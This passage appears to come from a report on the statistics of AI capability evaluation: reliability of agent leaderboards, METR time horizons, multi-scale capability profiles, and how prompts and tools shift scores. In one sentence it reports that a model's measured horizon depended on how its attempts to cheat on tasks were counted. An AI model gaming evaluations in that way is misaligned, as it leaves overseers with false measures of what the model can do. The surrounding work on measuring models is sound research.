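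Repeating each task reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two-thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions the evaluator drew. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates both clustered and paired standard errors from item-level results.

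### The claim decides what counts as error

An evaluation's results can depend on the evaluator's other choices as well as the tasks. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, deals with several such choices at once. For example, a student's essay mark depends on the student, the topic and the examiner. Evaluators can use the theory to estimate how much variance the topic and the examiner each add, and then to project how reliable the marks would be with more topics or examiners. For AI models, the conditions that vary include tasks, prompts, scaffolds and repeated runs.

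Whether variance counts as signal or error depends on the claim being made. If a model does well partly because it suits a particular scaffold, that advantage should count as signal for a company that will deploy this exact combination, but as error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

For ranking models, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + IM/nᵢ + MA/nₐ + e/(nᵢnₐ))

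where IM and MA are single symbols, not products:

- M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- IM is the variance that arises because some models are better at some tasks.
- MA is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds.
- e is the remaining variance, including chance.
- nᵢ is the number of tasks, and nₐ is the number of scaffolds.

A task's general difficulty does not affect how models rank, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. A scaffold that helps all models equally does not affect the ranking either.

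Take M = 1, IM = 2, MA = 0.5 and e = 3.29. (The value of e is the standard one for pass-or-fail results when the evaluator measures ability in log-odds; the others are invented.) With one scaffold and 50 tasks, reliability is

1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.066) = 0.62

If the true differences and the errors both follow bell curves, a reliability of 0.62 means that the test puts a random pair of models in the right order about 79% of the time. Raising the number of tasks to 500 increases reliability only to 0.66. Four scaffolds with 50 tasks each give 0.85, or about 87% of pairs in the right order, with 200 runs per model instead of 500. Running the same 25 tasks in two scaffolds would raise reliability from 0.62 to 0.72 without any extra runs.

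Adding tasks shrinks IM/nᵢ and e/(nᵢnₐ) towards zero but does not change MA/nₐ. With one scaffold, reliability therefore can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. With four scaffolds, the maximum is 0.89.

Other claims need other formulas. When the claim is about model-scaffold pairs, MA counts as signal instead of error, as does any general difference between scaffolds. When the claim is about the level of a score, such as whether a model passes a safety threshold, general task difficulty also counts as error, because an easier set of tasks could lift the model past the threshold. The table covers four claims for the example with one scaffold and 50 tasks, assuming variances of 6 for task difficulty, 0.5 for general differences between scaffolds, and 2 for how well scaffolds suit particular tasks.

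| Claim | Reliability |
|---|---|
| This model-scaffold pair ranks above that one | 0.93 |
| This pair would score about the same on other tasks | 0.88 |
| This model ranks above that one | 0.62 |
| This model would score about the same on other tasks and with another scaffold | 0.44 |

The evaluator needs estimates of the variances before using any of these formulas. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use, then projecting which extra items, prompts or repeats would help most. It treats the result as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule, because the result depends on the prompts and graders in the pilot.

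Many evaluators repeat the same test several times and take agreement between runs as a sign of reliability. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how misleading this can be. In the simulation, three language models grade 120 pieces of writing by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination of model and wording. For a typical combination, agreement between runs is 0.93. But if other models and wordings count as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single run is 0.74. Five runs of one combination raise it only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

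Kishore also shows how imprecise the estimates can be. With only three models in the simulation, the 95% interval for the variance in how severely the models grade runs from 0.02 to 4.1.

### How reliable agent leaderboards are

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) applies generalizability theory to 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. Most of the runs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison organized at Princeton that covers nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks, used as a check, are small sets from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks.

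Across the nine main benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed model-scaffold pairs, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Five of the nine show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
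| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two benchmarks with the most tasks are among the least reliable for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, because most of the remaining error comes from the scaffolds.

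Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models when both use the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The choice of scaffold also seems to change which tasks get solved, without making one scaffold better overall. They estimated an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depend more on the scaffold than on the model. An evaluator who uses only one scaffold can't detect these effects.

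These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.58. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran with both scaffolds, so the data provide hardly any evidence about how much the scaffold matters there. The general result, that fixed pairs are much easier to rank than models, is better supported than any single benchmark's estimate.

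*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. It found a reliability of 0.25 for ranking the models across all of them, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This is consistent with the low figures from Hardy and colleagues, but it would be almost as consistent with high ones, because five models are too few for a precise estimate.

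Large task sets are still useful. The ceiling applies to ranking models when the choice of scaffold is uncertain. When estimating how often one fixed system succeeds on bookkeeping tasks, say 60% of the time, the scaffold adds no error, and the margin of error still depends on the number of tasks and task families.

### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

A leaderboard that combines several benchmarks can support a wider claim about agents in general. Hardy and colleagues show why breadth helps. If the evaluator divides N tasks equally among b benchmarks, the error in ranking models is

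error = MA/nₐ + (BM + BMA/nₐ)/b + (IM + e/nₐ)/N

BM is the variance from some models doing better on some benchmarks. BMA is the variance that depends on the particular combination of benchmark, model and scaffold. For a fixed N, adding benchmarks shrinks the middle term and leaves the other two unchanged.

In the leaderboard data, M is estimated at about 0.61 and BM + BMA at about 0.57. With one scaffold and one benchmark, a model's advantage on that benchmark therefore affects its score almost as much as its general ability does. With nine benchmarks, the BM + BMA term falls to about 0.06, and Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from 0.44 to 0.75 with the same total number of tasks.

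Spreading a small number of tasks across many benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and reach a reliability of roughly 0.71. Hardy and colleagues tested this approach by drawing 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the full benchmarks, but the top model was the same in only 83% of the draws. Using so few tasks may be acceptable for a general ranking, but less so for announcing which model is best.

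Pooling benchmarks is appropriate only when the claim is about all these kinds of work. If the claim is about web browsing, the evaluation should measure a model's particular strength at web browsing, and adding eight other benchmarks would obscure it. The benchmarks also have to separate the models. CORE-Bench Hard separates them best, and removing it reduced the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark.

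Hardy and colleagues also compared their adjusted estimates of model ability with results on four outside benchmarks. The average agreement in how models ranked was 0.79 for the adjusted estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. This is promising, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

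*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a much larger and more varied group of over 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and instruction-following. Differences between benchmarks accounted for about 43% of the variance in scores. Most of this is probably because some benchmarks are harder than others, which affects a model's score but not its rank if every model takes all six. Who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, and the model's architecture for about 4%. The 9% is hard to interpret because it also includes the effects of training data, tuning and documentation.

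The study found a strong general factor, meaning that models which did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. This finding is compatible with the low reliabilities on the agent leaderboard because reliability depends on which models are compared. Thousands of models of very different sizes are easy to tell apart, but leading models are often close in ability, which makes M small and lowers reliability even if the benchmark is good.

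*AI Cartography* also found that results on individual questions remained correlated after accounting for general ability and for the benchmark each question came from. Some of the statistical models fitted well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. The groups of tasks with correlated results therefore don't always match the families an evaluator can name, and a design effect based on those families may be too small.

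The top of the ranking was the least stable. After adjustment for these sources of variation, only one model from the original top 1% remained there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one, but such a large difference between the two rankings is a good reason to distrust small gaps between the leading models.

### Reliable results can still be wrong

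The most important limitation Hardy and colleagues give for their agent study is that reliability is not validity. A flaw that affects all tasks in the same way, such as a grader that rewards confident language, can even raise reliability by adding a stable difference between models.

Kishore built a flaw of this kind into the simulation by making the language models give higher grades to longer texts. With four wordings and three models, reliability was 0.93, and agreement with human graders passed the usual thresholds. The flaw appeared only when Kishore compared each text's length with the gap between the models' grades and the human grades.

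The problem also occurs with real data. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of elementary school math lessons. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to those of trained observers, and were often negatively correlated with how much the teachers' students had learned. Combining the models' ratings made this worse, even when Hardy and Kim kept only the judgments that all the models agreed on.

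## Placing tasks on scales of difficulty

An average score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test, as Burden's mazes showed. A 2022 paper at IJCAI, an AI conference, gave a more extreme example. An agent succeeds in 50 of 100 trials, so its score is 50%. If the evaluator adds 1,000 trivial trials and the agent passes them all, its score rises to 1,050 out of 1,100, or 95%, although the agent has not changed.

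The evaluator can avoid this by sorting the tasks by difficulty and reporting the success rate at each level. Trivial trials then make the rate at the easiest level more precise without changing the rates at the other levels.

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of a test item from models' answers, so a difficult item is one that few models get right. These estimates work for ranking models, but few readers would know what a difficulty of 1.3 means. Evaluators have therefore looked for scales that mean something outside the test, such as the time a skilled person needs for a task, or ratings of the knowledge and reasoning it demands.

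### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, mostly for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When there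 are no usable human times, METR uses an estimate, usually from an expert.

The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

Pr(success) = σ(b(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same function as in item response theory, t is the task's human length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside the brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one hour to two changes the expression by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

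In the fit, each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as an unrelated task, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as independent and treating them as one. The design effect formula would also give an effective number of four if the correlation within the family were 0.2.

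Once METR has h and b, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.7. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 1/0.7 is about 0.138. The 80% horizon is 240 × 0.138, or about 33 minutes. With a steeper slope of 1.2, it would be about 76 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

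METR calculates error bars with a three-level bootstrap. In each round, a program randomly draws task families, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve. The error bar covers the middle 95% of the estimates from many rounds.

The logistic shape is an assumption. In a March 2026 review of its method, METR compared it with other shapes by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks would have stayed in the data. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, slightly ahead of the headline version, which gives each model its own slope. This comparison is not part of the routine calculation.

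### What a horizon of two hours means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long a model can work alone. An AI agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than the human.

It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to use the model would probably learn more from knowing which tasks are in each third than from the horizon.

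METR compares models with contractors who are new to the project, on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. A professional who knows the codebase may need much less time for equivalent work. One of the original METR researchers has also pointed out that a horizon of X hours does not mean an employer can hand over all tasks shorter than X, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

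### How the choice of tasks changes the result

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the suite, has 228 tasks in about 80 families. The tasks range in length from about a second to between 20 and 30 hours. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

The resulting intervals are wide, especially for strong models. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model this strong passes nearly every task in the suite, so there are few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

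Changing the suite also changed the estimates. Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of the much older GPT-4. METR had also moved to new testing software, but this accounts for only a small part of the change. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, progress looked faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to having no rigid rule for selecting them. Plotting results against human time therefore reduces the problem of the undefined domain but doesn't solve it.

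The curve also has a weakness at the easy end. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR still considers the selection of tasks a larger source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

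Horizons differ far more between domains. Those in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but in tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen they are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR. The same researcher estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. So "a horizon of five hours" is incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

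In some domains, human time hardly predicts success. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. Similarly, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. A curve fitted to such data would be almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% success would be close to meaningless.

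Even where the method works, it can't measure very high reliability. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for the invented model above, but this extends the curve far beyond what the data support. METR's researcher estimates that a direct measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. That number is plausible because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. With many fewer tasks, an evaluator could not reliably tell it from a perfect model. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

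### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a curve that can rise at varying rates but never fall. In a second version, they also gave each task its own hidden difficulty, as in item response theory, and allowed tasks in the same family to be harder or easier together.

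They found that difficulty rises roughly in a straight line over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in the suite is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their versions by dividing the families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both versions did better on average than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and that curve had generally done better than METR's original. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These models are all old, so the correction matters more for the history of AI progress than for today's leading models.

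The reanalysis also shows that repeated attempts at the same task add little information. A model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent once the task's length was known.

Nguyen and Fithian's second version gives each AI model an ability score, which is not in units of time. Strangely, after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the horizons from the simple logistic curve, and matched them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. They suggest that the simple method may be inadvertently estimating general ability on the suite. This would support using METR's chart to compare models but weaken the case for taking its hours literally.

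Their analysis assumes that the tasks are representative, that a single number can describe a task's difficulty, and that METR measured the human times well. The last assumption is shaky. By METR's own analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from late November, included this uncertainty in its horizon estimates, which widened the intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because if every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve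 and the rate of growth would stay the same.

The known errors also bias the estimates in different directions. Some tasks are probably listed among the longest because somebody overestimated how long they take, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for noise lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler counted those failures as evidence that the task takes longer than the recorded successes suggest, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

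If better engineers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and METR's trend would understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The doubling time is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, at least within the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight-line pattern, and the line could flatten again or steepen above 30 hours.

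### METR's update of November 2026

During 2026, the leading models became too capable for the old suite to measure well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks. One was a constrained version of a popular speed competition in AI research, and another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments.

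Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones relevant to automating AI research.

Progress on the longer tasks has continued at an exponential rate. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

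The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Models have also improved at these tasks. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". A model can presumably clear the bar without producing something METR would use. Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for this kind of work, because there are so few judgment tasks and the results are ratings instead of hours.

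Part of the gap probably comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and a program rewards its successes, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Tasks that a computer can check are therefore convenient for both evaluation and training. One of METR's researchers had already warned that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise, and that a suite of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate real-world performance.

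The new estimate of about a week is also based on weaker evidence than the old estimates of a few hours, because most of the human times in the new suite are experts' estimates, not measurements. METR can hardly avoid this, since timing several professionals on a week-long task would take weeks of skilled work for a single data point. But errors in experts' estimates now affect most of the scale, not just the top.

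The result supports the claim that the best models can do long, well-specified technical tasks with checkable outputs, including many that would take an engineer days. It does not show that they can do a week of research, because much of that week goes into deciding what to do.

### Many scales instead of one

The time a task takes people combines everything that makes it hard for them. A task might take two days because it requires a long chain of reasoning, or because it requires reading 600 invoices. The first task could be very hard for an AI model and the second trivial.

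*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) separates these demands with 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand. Some rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, paying attention to detail, or understanding what other people think. Others cover knowledge of particular fields, and the rest cover features of the task itself, such as how unusual it is. A language model applies the rubrics to each task instance, giving it a level for each of the 18 demands.

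Much as METR does, the evaluator then measures how a model's success rate falls as the demand rises on each scale. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in knowledge of tax law. One task demands level 3 reasoning and level 1 tax knowledge, and another demands level 1 reasoning and level 3 tax knowledge. The average demand is the same, but the model will probably pass the first task and fail the second. A single scale of difficulty would have to rate the two tasks as equally hard, or rate one as harder for every model.

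Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks from existing benchmarks. The ratings showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A test of logical reasoning drawn from civil service exams also required a lot of specialist knowledge, so a low score could reflect weak reasoning or missing knowledge. A test of reasoning about time contained only questions of medium difficulty, so it measures very weak and very strong models poorly.

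They also used the demand levels to predict whether a model would succeed on new instances. Their predictor did better than two less transparent methods, one that used numerical representations of the question's text and one that used a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. This is the most useful finding for claims of general capability, which are mostly about untested tasks. An evaluator who knows what a new kind of bookkeeping task demands can estimate a model's chances on it without first building a benchmark.

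One weakness of this approach is that the 18 scales are a theory of what makes tasks hard, so the profile will lack any dimension the theory lacks. When a model fails a task that makes high demands on several scales, we can't tell which ability was missing. The 15 models are far behind those of late 2026, and the tasks came from existing benchmarks, which seldom resemble a week-long project. The method would be more convincing if somebody showed that the profiles of current models predict their results on METR's judgment tasks or the Remote Labor Index.

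### One number or a profile

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) goes to the other extreme and puts every model on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that no single benchmark can track progress for long, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The paper therefore combines benchmarks. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A statistical model can then place all the benchmarks and AI models on a common scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

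The drawback of the index is that its units mean nothing by themselves. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an external measure such as human time. A time horizon is easier to understand but applies to fewer kinds of work.

A single score suits claims such as "this is the strongest model so far" or "progress has sped up", because a general factor runs across benchmarks, as *AI Cartography* found. But an overall score can hide a reversal in a particular field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that chose a programming assistant by overall score would have picked the weaker programmer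 of the two, at least by these benchmarks.

A high position on the index also does not guarantee any particular standard of work, because the index only shows how a model compares with other models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two newer models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, were at the top of the ECI when Hong tested them.

Converting one scale into another adds a further risk. Some forecasters estimate a model's METR horizon from its ECI score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do. A more cautious reading is that they describe a different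 domain. METR's original tasks were self-contained and a program could score them, while work inside a company depends on context and often on somebody's opinion of the result. METR found a gap of similar size between software and visual computer use. The gap Naam found is still a serious problem for anyone who took the charts as a forecast of ordinary office work.

The same caution applies to horizons on other benchmarks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known set of math problems solved by programming. It found the horizons useful for comparing models, but treats them as summaries of one benchmark because they depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

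A profile is usually better than a single scale for testing a claim that a model can do a whole kind of work, because one weak ability can make the claim false. A bookkeeper who reasons very well but does not know the tax rules is not much use, and averaging the two abilities would hide the problem. An evaluator with only one scale can get part of the benefit by reporting the success rate for each task family at each level of difficulty.

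## Which prompts, tools and numbers of attempts to allow

A model that gets one message and has to reply at once may fail to reconcile a company's accounts. The same model might do it easily with a spreadsheet program, an hour and permission to start again. Because a score depends on both the task and the methods allowed, the evaluator has to choose them together. For example, long multiplication tests careful arithmetic if the model has no calculator, but it tests hardly anything if the model has one.

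### Matching the method to the claim

Some claims are about ordinary use, meaning what a person gets by typing a request and accepting the answer. Others are about best current use, meaning what a skilled user can get with today's best prompts and tools. Others are about latent ability, meaning what someone could get from the model with enough effort, including further training.

| Permitted method-type | Claim it supports |
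|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | Ordinary use, for people who happen to word the request that way |
| Several wordings | Ordinary use if the evaluator averages them, best current use if the evaluator picks the best |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Best current use |
| Extended reasoning before the answer | Ordinary use if it is the default setting, otherwise best current use |
| Tools, such as search or a code interpreter | Ordinary use if the product includes them, otherwise best current use |
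| An agent scaffold | Best current use, or ordinary use of that particular agent |
| Many attempts | Best current use if the user can tell which attempt succeeded, otherwise at most latent ability |
| Training on similar tasks | Latent ability |

The setting for extended reasoning can greatly affect a model's score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four similar questions. It counted a family as reliably solved only if the model got all four right on every attempt. Turning Google's Gemini 4 Carbon down from high effort to low reduced this score by 42 points on math and algorithmic questions but only 3 on visual ones. The scores of two other Gemini 4 models barely changed at low effort. In an older test, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that switching off reasoning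 lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by up to 8 points on the American law school entrance exam.

Task-specific training can change a comparison between models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. The open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of attempts as released and 60.8% after reinforcement learning in the same test environment, which put it about level with GPT-6 Astra, which passed 58.3% without such training. The 51.7% is the relevant score for a company that will use the model as released, and the 60.8% for someone worried about what others could train it to do.

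### One wording is a sample of one

Users word the same request in many ways, but a benchmark usually uses only one wording. If the claim covers all those users, the evaluation needs to sample wordings as well as tasks. Evaluators who test only one wording can't tell how much the choice affects the results, and the same is true of scaffolds.

Early studies found that the format of a prompt could greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the separator after "Answer". On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two equivalent formats. The typical effect was much smaller. Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5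 points.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded each task's instructions, usually in more than 150 ways. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million instances in all. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. Rewording also changed rankings, and one model came first of 11 on a task with one wording but ninth with another.

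Some of this came from the scoring. On two of the three benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues required the answer to match the expected text exactly, so a wording that led a model to write "The answer is B" instead of "B" could get a right answer marked wrong. Sclar and colleagues mostly looked at which of the listed answers the model gave the highest probability, which can differ from what it would have written freely. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared rigid scoring methods with a language model that judged the written answers. On a multiple-choice science test, the rigid method was again to take the listed answer with the highest probability. Scored that way, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge read what the model wrote, the standard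 deviation was half a point. The judge's scoring also raised the average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92.

A language model is not always necessary as a judge. On a math benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Better scoring did not remove all of the template's effect, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people graded a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. Gains on some questions and losses on others can cancel out in the average. Similarly, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that in four models, an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular pairing of a template and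 an example.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, also use a language model as judge but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Hua and colleagues. They reworded each problem itself in about 20 ways and tested eight open models. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of a school math benchmark, but got only 38.2% of the problems right under every wording. This gap is compatible with an average loss of a few points, because even a fairly steady model will often get at least one of 20 rewordings wrong. If a model gets each rewording of the problems it originally solved right 95.6% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 right for only 41% of those problems, or about 38% of the whole benchmark. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but this is largely because a model at 93% can gain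 at most 7 points. Another model, not a person, checked that each rewording kept its meaning, so some of the failures may come from rewordings that changed the problem.

Prompt wording appears to matter less for stronger models, at least on questions with definite answers. Ku gave models 1,037 law exam questions with three different prompts: a bare request, instructions to act as an expert and follow a set method, and an order to reply with one letter only. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively, but scores that high leave little room for any effect to show. Two much weaker models showed no significant differences either, but their results were too noisy to rule out a gap of 2 percentage points.

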